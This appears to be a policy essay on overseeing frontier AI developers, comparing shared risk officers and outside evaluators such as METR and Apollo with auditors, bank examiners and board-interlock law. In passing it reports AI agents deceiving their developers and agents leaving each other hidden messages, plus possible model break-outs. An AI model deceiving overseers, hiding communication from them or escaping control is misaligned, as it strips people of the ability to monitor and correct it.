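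The Cayman Islands government chose to license directors who hold many seats instead of limiting how many they can hold. Conyers' *Directors Registration and Licensing* (2023) explains that, under a 2014 law, anyone who wants to be a director of 20 or more regulated funds or similar companies generally needs a professional director's licence. Directors with fewer seats only have to register. The regulator checks whether licence applicants are fit for the role and can attach conditions, so it can see who holds many seats and intervene. Maples Group's *Cayman Islands Director Registration* shows that the system was still operating in 2025.

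### Who does this job at AI developers

Leading AI developers give the main risk roles to their own staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company applies its safety framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in 2024. OpenAI created a head of preparedness role to lead its work on severe risks, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises management. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils of senior staff.

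Kaplan serves only one company, but as both its chief science officer and its safety officer. These roles can also conflict, because a chief science officer wants research to advance and a safety officer may need to slow it down. GDPR allows a data protection officer to have other duties only if they do not cause a conflict of interests.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a comparable rule. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company can partly meet the requirement to assign responsibilities by having a board committee oversee severe risks and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor how the company manages them. That executive can't also run research or product development. Anthropic could comply by giving this monitoring job to someone other than Kaplan.

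The Code also requires companies to give the people responsible for these risks suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum hours and does not require the monitoring executive to work for only one company. But the role belongs to a member of the company's management, so a consultant who visits once a week would not easily fit it. Small and medium-sized companies can assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

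American state laws leave more to the developer. California requires large frontier developers to describe how their internal governance ensures that they follow their safety frameworks, but it does not require them to appoint a risk officer or maintain a particular level of staffing. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

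California's framework requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with forty employees would have the most reason to share an officer, but that law doesn't require it to explain who manages its risks. Investment advisers identify their compliance chiefs in regulatory filings, so analysts can count the chiefs who serve several firms. None of these AI rules creates a comparable public register, so outsiders can't count the small developers that use part-time or outsourced risk officers.

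### What a shared risk officer would need

Deadlines for reporting incidents make availability especially important. Under California's law, developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU Code calls for a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. An officer who worked only on Mondays could miss several of these deadlines unless someone else handled the early stages.

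If two small developers share a safety expert who spends half the week at each, each company could appoint a full-time deputy with authority to pause a training run before the expert arrives. The deputy would need less specialist knowledge, but would have to know the company's systems and recognise when to call for help. Sharing would then save less money than it first seems, because the companies would pay three people instead of two.

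The expert would also need access to logs and test results without having to ask management. Otherwise, a company could show good results on the expert's regular day and hold back the worrying ones until later. Even with full access, the expert would need time to review material the deputy had not selected.

Officers who are not employees are harder to protect from dismissal. California's law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain serious dangers, but an outsourced officer working as a contractor may not qualify. A company could also decline to renew the contract. The EDPB wants data protection officers' independence protected whatever form their contract takes, and a shared AI risk officer would need the same protection. A long notice period and a rule that only the board can end the contract would make it harder for a chief executive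 to remove an officer who had raised an alarm.

Having several clients would make an officer more independent only if the other clients were willing to keep someone who had just embarrassed a chief executive. In a small industry, news would spread quickly, and an officer known for stopping training runs could lose work at other firms.

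## Independence, confidentiality and competition law when clients are rivals

The classic argument that having several clients makes an overseer harder to intimidate comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), which is about accountants.

### Why having many clients can protect an auditor

An auditor has to learn a new client's business, and a client that changes auditors has to pay for that learning again. An established auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the yearly work costs, which gives it a financial reason to keep each client. The client can then put pressure on the auditor by threatening to dismiss it if it reports something damaging.

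But if the auditor keeps quiet and the truth comes out later, its signature no longer reassures investors, so its other clients leave or pay less. An auditor with more clients therefore risks losing more future earnings by keeping quiet.

In a simplified version, *w* is the share of the auditor's future earnings that comes from the client applying the pressure. Reporting the problem loses that client, so it costs *w*. Let *p* be the chance that a cover-up comes to light, and *s* the share of the auditor's other earnings that this would destroy. Reporting is the better choice for the auditor when

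*p* × [*w* + *s*(1 − *w*)] > *w*

If exposure would destroy the whole business (*s* = 1), this reduces to *p* > *w*. With a 20% chance of exposure, an auditor with twenty equal clients does better by reporting, because each client provides only 5% of its earnings, but an auditor with two equal clients does better by keeping quiet, because each provides 50%.

The argument leaves out that the deposit belongs to the firm, while individuals within it decide what to report. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the audit firm's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen approved the misleading accounts that led to its own collapse. One likely reason is that the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

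However, depending on a large client does not always make auditors lenient. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies that found auditors reported more cautiously when a client was large relative to the local office. A big client's failure can expose the auditor to lawsuits and bad publicity, which may outweigh the fees. AI evaluators have less reason to fear lawsuits from investors, so this finding is only limited reassurance about them.

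### Evaluators can lose access instead of fees

METR has worked with five AI developers, but most of its partnerships are with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose much more than 20% of its work if either left. METR charges the developers no fees, but they give it access to their models and staff voluntarily and can withdraw that access.

An evaluator's other clients may also react differently from an auditor's. A company leaves a disgraced auditor because its investors want accounts they can trust. An AI developer might not mind that its evaluator had been lenient with a rival, and might even hope for the same treatment. It might be more worried by an evaluator that had just embarrassed a rival.

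This can reverse DeAngelo's conclusion. Suppose one developer provides 20% of an evaluator's access, and covering up a problem there carries a 30% chance of being discovered and losing all access. If only that developer withdraws after a report, the evaluator loses 20% of its access by reporting and an average of 30% by keeping quiet, so it should report. But if the report also scares other developers into withdrawing a quarter of the remaining access, the evaluator loses 40% by reporting, and keeping quiet becomes the better choice.

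METR's donors may give it the same incentive to report honestly that an auditor's other clients provide. They give money because they trust its findings, and many would probably stop if they learned it had hidden a danger. To keep this money separate from the companies it assesses, METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Other evaluators have different rules on financial ties. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Transluce now assesses OpenAI, so its largest disclosed tie is to OpenAI's rival, Anthropic. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce gives no funder editorial control, but losing a third of its revenue would still hurt it. Apollo Research takes a more commercial approach, described in *Our Norms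 on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks for payment at market rates, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture easily meets DeAngelo's test, because it is so large that losing these fees would barely affect it. But it also has a business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to bring Claude to corporate customers, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. That partnership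 is probably a bigger threat to Accenture's independence than the evaluation fee.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, credits METR with candour but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to do the same at Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules.

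Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens from developers, which would be worth millions of dollars, and that its funding is indirectly linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

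The funding chain is the weaker part of this case, because a donor two steps removed has little obvious control over what METR writes about Anthropic. Friendships and career hopes are a stronger concern because they affect the people who do the writing. METR also competes with AI companies for staff, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that it is "not immune from conflicting incentives" (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). She sold all her OpenAI shares to limit any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

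The most specific criticism is about jobs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this itself. But it could still answer "No" on the checklist it used from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because the checklist covers only whether evaluators are also working for the company or its direct competitors at the time.

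Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman notes that this is missing from the report's checklist. Someone negotiating for a job at a developer, by contrast, has a direct personal reason to please it, much like the Andersen partner. It is hard to see why METR could not have moved that person to other work.

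A standard written for one company at a time can also miss conflicts between rivals. Goodfire assesses OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

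METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. One of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Responding to criticism about the investigation, a METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after it had ended. That is a good answer about the investigation, but it does not cover METR's later work at OpenAI. METR would need to keep the investigator away from that work or disclose the tie.

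Gyges mainly criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. METR had already described its role more modestly. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. That statement is harder to rely on now that METR publishes assessments of whole companies. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be a cheap way to settle some of the argument.

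METR's published findings do not seem softened to protect its friends, since they include deception by the companies' AI agents and weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. But nobody can tell whether an evaluator with fewer personal ties would have been harsher. The friendships could also make METR too harsh, if its staff and their friends all expect an AI catastrophe and overestimate the danger. The ties matter most when METR compares rivals, because its staff may know far more people at one company than at another.

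### What an evaluator may tell a client's rival

An evaluator that finds a danger at one developer may be unable to warn another, because developers share unreleased models and internal documents on condition that the evaluator keeps them secret. They insist on this even more when the evaluator also works for their competitors.

METR keeps many of these secrets even from its own staff. The rules that METR (2026) published in February set six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model a random animal codename, and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its outputs. Staff may not use private information to comment on a developer. Outside official communications, they should also avoid remarks such as "no lab can do this yet", which could reveal what METR has seen in confidence.

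These barriers protect clients, but they also limit what METR can learn from having several. Suppose a METR team finds that one developer's agents are leaving each other messages in internal software. Under rules like these, the team could not simply tell colleagues at another developer what had happened. METR's methods circulate more freely inside the organisation, so the team could design a general test for hidden messages and suggest using it everywhere. The second developer would then get the test without learning that the problem had already occurred elsewhere.

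If an evaluator had seen the messages that OpenAI's agents began exchanging in May, and had been free to warn Anthropic and Meta, the two companies could have started looking for break-outs by their own models about two months earlier.

Leaving out a company's name does little to hide its identity in such a small industry. If METR told one of its five developers that "another client" had a problem, there would be only four candidates, and the details might reveal which one it was. A developer that expected its problems to reach competitors might also show METR less.

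Around 1980, two American accounting firms were sued over a similar dilemma. Arthur Andersen audited both an investment fund and a company that was overcharging it, and a jury found Andersen liable for failing to tell the fund what it knew. Alexander Grant warned its clients that a payroll company, also a client, was insolvent. The payroll company sued for breach of confidence and won. An AI evaluator would be wise to settle in its contracts when it may warn one client about another, so that it doesn't have to choose between two possible lawsuits.

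Such a clause could let the evaluator tell other developers about a serious danger, without revealing trade secrets, once the affected company has had a few days to fix it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member developers had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But this depends on the affected company choosing to report the problem, whereas an evaluator could report it even if the company preferred to wait.

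An overseer that holds several rivals' secrets is also a valuable target for thieves, and one successful theft could harm several developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security.

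### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Confidentiality rules also affect the employees evaluators rely on for information. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

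The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other internal bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They said OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and had the support of senior staff.

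Wang's case was different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove that access, but the IT department failed to. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the policies and messages involved, and both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has good reason to control what employees tell METR, because METR also works inside Anthropic. An employee can reveal too much while trying to help an investigation. But if the rules were still changing, a sudden dismissal would make other employees wary of talking to evaluators even when they are allowed to.

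Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as an embedded assessor in November. With an approved list of contacts, like the one in Apollo's agreement, employees know whom they may contact, but the list also excludes anyone OpenAI did not think to include.

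### The American ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law from 1914, forbids the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. "Officer" means someone the board elects or chooses. A director of both could discourage them from competing or help them collude. The government does not have to prove harm, because the shared position is itself illegal.

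The law has exceptions for small companies and small overlaps. Both corporations must have capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold that rises each year and was about $54 million in 2026. Two companies may also share a director if

- either one's competing sales are below about $5.4 million;
- either one's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales; or
- each one's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

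If two companies become competitors after the director joins, the director generally has a year to leave one of them. Section 8 does not cover banks, which have their own rules.

Many companies seem to ignore the ban. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, in *Anticompetitive Directors* (2025), found 2,309 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors. Among companies for which they could identify at least five directors, 8.1% had such a link, as did 10.5% of those in software. They used an investment database to identify competitors, so a court might disagree that some of the pairs compete.

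Miles and colleagues also counted cases in which two employees of the same investment fund sat on the boards of competing companies. With these cases included, 13.4% of the companies had a link to a competitor. It is doubtful whether the ban covers such cases, although the researchers argue that the two employees could count as agents of one investor. About 65% of the people who personally sat on the boards of two competitors led investment funds with stakes in those companies, so they stood to gain if the companies competed less.

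The law may not be the main reason leading AI developers share no directors, since companies elsewhere often break it. The developers are also under close public scrutiny, and each would hesitate to show its research plans to a rival's director.

### *Musk v. Altman* and the question of observers

Elon Musk brought a Section 8 claim against OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*. The claim concerned Reid Hoffman's former seats on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and the later attendance of Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, at OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Microsoft gave up the observer's seat in July 2024.

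In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department gave the court their view of the law, without taking a side on the facts. They argued that a director's resignation does not automatically end a Section 8 case, since the person could return or the companies could still benefit from what they had learned. They also argued that companies cannot avoid the ban by sending an observer instead of a director. This second argument is reasonable because an observer hears the same secrets as the voting members, but the text of the law mentions only directors and officers.

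Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025, including the part about shared board members. The case went to trial in spring 2026 on claims that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, not on Section 8. Refusing a preliminary injunction does not settle what the law means, so companies that rely on observers still face some risk.

### Which AI overseers the ban covers

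| Role at two competing AI developers | Does Section 8 apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Director of both companies | Yes, unless an exception applies | How much the companies compete |
| Risk officer chosen by both boards | Yes, unless an exception applies | Whether the board or management made the appointment |
| Director of one and observer at the other | Yes, in the agencies' view | Whether courts will agree |
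| Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and director of a rival | Probably | Whether a nonprofit competes through the company it controls |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and director of a rival | Not by its wording | Whether a court would treat the trustee as a director in practice |
| Outside evaluator of both | No | Whether passing on secrets breaks other competition laws |

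The exceptions allow companies to share directors and officers where this could harm monitoring most. A start-up with $3 million in sales could legally share a director with OpenAI, and that director would have good reason to put OpenAI first. Small developers could also share a risk officer, but if they grew, the officer might have to leave one of them just as its models became more dangerous.

Most members of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the board of the company it controls, so the law clearly applies to them. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, however, Zico Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, though he can observe the company's board meetings. If he also joined a rival's board, his position would raise the question left open in *Musk v. Altman*.

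A trustee could learn much about Anthropic's plans and help choose its directors without being covered by a law meant to stop rivals from sharing influence and secrets. Christiano left the Trust more than two years before he joined OpenAI's board, so whether the law covers trustees did not matter in his case.

Section 8 doesn't stop METR from working for any number of competitors, because it is not a director or officer of any of them. But the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, including through a go-between. If METR told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to release its next model, and the companies used METR to coordinate their launches, all three could be violating the Act. A warning about a security flaw carries much less risk, since it doesn't help companies fix prices or avoid competing. An agreement to delay releases until everyone had fixed the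 flaw would need more careful legal advice.

### When nobody checks the combination

Even when each of an expert's roles is lawful, perhaps nobody has considered them together. Kahl (2026) makes this argument in *One Expert, Many Seats* about Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund then awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

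The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board had no part in choosing individual grants. Kahl accepts that this is an important safeguard but says advisers may influence a fund's priorities before anyone applies. In its answer, the government did not say what interests the advisers had declared or whether any had stepped aside. Kahl presents this as a question for the institutions, not an accusation against Bengio.

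The underlying problem is that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement office reviewing a contract and a grant panel reviewing applications can both follow their rules without asking how one of an expert's roles affects the other. Kahl wants each institution, rather than a global supervisor, to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is offering, and not to assume that someone else has done so.

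Kahl cites the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, as a good example because officials assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them. But two months earlier, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) had reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged that there were conflicts. Declarations therefore do not guarantee an independent panel, but they let institutions decide which conflicts they can accept.

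AI developers and their evaluators have the same gap. OpenAI can review Christiano's interests as a board member, and METR can review those of the investigator who is married to him. Neither review would necessarily cover what happens if METR criticises OpenAI's safety committee, or if the committee has to decide how much access METR should get. Those questions would come up only if someone at OpenAI or METR looked at both roles together.

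## Seat limits, dedicated teams and second evaluators

One option is to limit how many roles an expert can hold. Shareholder advisers, banking law and many companies already set such limits for directors, though they count seats differently.

### Limits on board seats

ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, recommends voting against directors who sit on the boards of more than five listed companies. For chief executives of listed companies, the limit is three boards, including their own, according to Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart* (2026). ISS kept these limits for 2026, although its *Proposed Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* lists them as under ongoing consideration.

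European law is stricter for banks. Under Article 91 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a director of a significant bank can hold at most four non-executive seats, or one executive seat and two non-executive ones. Supervisors can allow one more non-executive seat. Companies also set their own limits. Between 2006 and 2016, the share of S&P 500 companies that restricted their directors' other seats rose from 27% to 74%, according to ECGI.

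Hauser found that when directors lost a board seat through a merger, their remaining companies became slightly more profitable. This is the best clue to what a seat limit might achieve, but unlike a merger, a limit would let directors choose which seat to give up. Since directors favour their more prestigious boards, they would probably leave the least prestigious one. A limit could therefore protect OpenAI's share of an expert's time while a start-up lost its only specialist.

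Ljungqvist and Raff oppose uniform limits because some companies benefit when their director learns from another board. AI developers may well be among them. A limit also does harm when experts are scarce. Suppose five developers each want a technical expert on their safety committee, but only three suitable people exist. All five can have one if each expert may serve on two committees, but a limit of one committee per expert leaves two developers without.

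The number of seats is also a poor measure of workload. Someone who sits on the boards of a listed company and its three listed subsidiaries has four seats under the ISS rule but one under the EU rule, which counts a corporate group once. The EU rule excludes seats at organisations whose aims are not mainly commercial, and ISS counts only listed companies. None of Zico Kolter's roles would count towards the ISS limit, and neither rule would restrict an evaluator such as METR.

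### Teams that work with one developer

An evaluator can instead take on several developers and assign separate staff to each. American regulators have long done this at the largest banks, where resident examiners work full-time on one institution. The earlier research on Federal Reserve supervisors suggests that the extra attention makes banks safer. A dedicated team also keeps secrets better. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, which is easier if nobody works on two rival developers at once.

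The "training-run assessments" that Apollo Research proposes would also suit dedicated teams. Outsiders would examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A team that stays for the whole training run can see that response as it happens, rather than reconstruct it from records as a visiting team must.

The main danger is that the team grows too close to the company. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and found that staff were too deferential to the banks. To limit this risk, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, generally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. A 2004 law also makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. A similar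 rule for AI evaluators would have covered the METR team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators.

Moving staff has its own drawback, as JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses showed. In 2012, the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by one of its investment offices, even though both the OCC and the New York Fed had teams dedicated to the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned to examine that office in 2008 and again in 2010, but carried out neither examination and never discussed the plans with the OCC. In a 2011 reorganisation, the New York Fed replaced key members of its team, who took much of the team's knowledge of the office with them.

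AI evaluators could repeat both mistakes. If Apollo's team at OpenAI changed halfway through a training run, the new members might not know which warning signs their predecessors had meant to follow up. METR and Apollo could also each assume that the other was examining a particular system. Written handovers and a shared list of unfinished checks would help protect against both problems with little effort, provided OpenAI let its assessors exchange them.

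### Who chooses the evaluator

A dedicated team still depends on the developer if the developer can choose and dismiss it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each wanted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. Research on financial auditors suggests that quality suffers most when auditors take on new clients quickly, so a deadline only weeks away could make overload worse.

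Several legislative proposals would make outside evaluation a legal duty. They differ mainly in whether the evaluators work for the government.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Revised House bill |
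| Anthropic's proposal | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Confidential draft, since leaked |
| California's ASSURE Act | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state | Introduced on 7 December |
| Massachusetts provision | Independent evaluators | Passed by the state Senate only |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face incident began. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Massachusetts provision could become law sooner, but it will lapse unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

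Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but it would not by itself stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year, which is the more realistic threat.

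*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) describes a California bill under which the state would assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A developer therefore could not punish a critical evaluator by choosing another one.

Good experimental evidence for this approach comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit,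 and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. A smoke measurement is also much easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI agent might deceive its developer.

Making evaluators independent of developers can reduce the variety of testing, because a single government team testing every model could miss the same problems in all of them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private evaluators because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and a new market would attract money and talent to develop them. This is a reasonable case for having many private evaluators, but not for letting developers choose among them. A state could assign the evaluators and let each use its own methods.

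### Changing evaluators regularly

Changing the evaluator every few years also protects against dependence. Since 2016, EU law has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. National governments can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it has two auditors at once.

Italy made auditor rotation compulsory much earlier, in 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there worked more hours in their first year, but companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. The extra work apparently did not make up for the new auditors' lack of knowledge of the company.

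How often teams should change depends on how long a new team takes to learn. If a team is half as effective in its first year as in later years, changing teams every two years would lose a quarter of what experienced teams could have achieved, while changing them every five years would lose a tenth. AI evaluators have worked inside developers for only a few months, so compulsory changes now would mostly interrupt their learning.

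In a more encouraging version from American banking, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and both keep their knowledge of each bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings both gave the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. With only one examiner, nobody could have told whether a good rating meant that the bank was sound or that the examiner was lenient.

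Rotation could also spread habits and secrets among AI developers. If four evaluators rotated among four developers once a year, each evaluator would have worked at all four within four years. Every developer would get a fresh perspective each year, but from an evaluator who had just left a rival. Moving staff within a single evaluator carries the same risk unless their new work does not involve another developer.

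### Whether two auditors are better than one

France has required two auditors at many companies since 1966. The auditors come from separate firms, divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint opinion. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found that French companies showed fewer signs of inflated earnings if at least one auditor came from the Big 4, and fewer still if both did. This suggests that the quality of the auditors matters, although companies that wanted to inflate their earnings may have avoided the Big 4. The study does not show that two auditors are better than one, because every company in it had two.

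Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, which allows a comparison between joint and single audits. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits there cost more but made no significant difference to the quality of accounts. The paper measured quality by abnormal accruals, which might not reveal a rare fraud that only a second auditor would have caught.

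*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a large audit firm and a small one conduct an audit together. Each may rely on the other's work, so their combined evidence can be less precise than what the large firm would have gathered alone. Evaluators who publish separate conclusions would have less opportunity to rely on each other than auditors who sign one opinion.

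The value of a second AI evaluator depends mainly on whether it uses different methods from the first. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates "confirmation", in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, from "robustness" assessments, in which they choose their own methods. One form of confirmation is to repeat a test with the same prompts and scoring. This can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran the test, or show that a small change in wording alters the result, but it can't reveal a danger that the test can't detect.

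Repeating a test is most useful when the first result is close to a danger threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, and the model has a 52% chance of solving each one. It will score below 50 by chance about 31% of the time. If a second evaluator runs the test independently, the chance that both scores fall below 50 is about 10%. But if the tasks don't require the dangerous ability, repeating the test will give the same false reassurance.

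Reviewing the method has the opposite weakness. A reviewer might notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the practical skill needed to make a weapon, but would miss a fault that appears only when someone runs the test. The Forum's report recommends combining approaches as a model gets closer to a dangerous threshold. That would save money on safer models, although the developer's own tests may determine which models count as safer.

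The Forum's warning about cost is sound, even though it represents AI developers, which have an interest in deciding when outside testing is worthwhile. A second evaluator needs computing power, detailed instructions and a nearly identical version of the model, and few organisations can do the work. Two evaluators with the same methods at OpenAI could leave another developer with none. The earlier calculation of shared mistakes also showed that adding evaluators of the same kind soon brings little benefit.

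Disagreements are also harder to interpret when evaluators use different methods. If Apollo finds a danger and METR does not, one of them may be wrong, or they may have tested different things. Common reporting rules would help without forcing everyone to use the same test. Canada's AI Safety Institute proposes general reporting principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which are meant to make results easier to compare.

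### Registers, minimum hours and shared warnings

A public register could show who oversees several developers and which developers share an evaluator. California approved a state register of AI auditors in September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*), but it does not have to be fully operating until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). A register would reveal overload only if it listed each auditor's clients and the hours its staff spend on them. It would also need to list senior staff's other roles and recent employers to reveal conflicts.

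A register is inexpensive, but it works only if somebody acts on the information in it. Developers might also object that rivals could use it to learn when an evaluator had begun testing a new model. Publishing the hours once a year would avoid most of that problem.

Requiring a minimum number of hours per client would address workload more directly than limiting the number of clients. China's securities regulator does both. Since September 2023, it has generally limited independent directors to three domestic listed companies, and it has required them to work on site at each one for at least 15 days a year.

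For AI evaluators, a minimum could grow with the size of the organisation. If it were 1,100 hours per developer per year, roughly what METR spent on its autumn assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator with ten full-time staff could serve at most sixteen developers, and one with three could serve at most four. In practice, both would need to take fewer to leave time for emergencies and building new tests.

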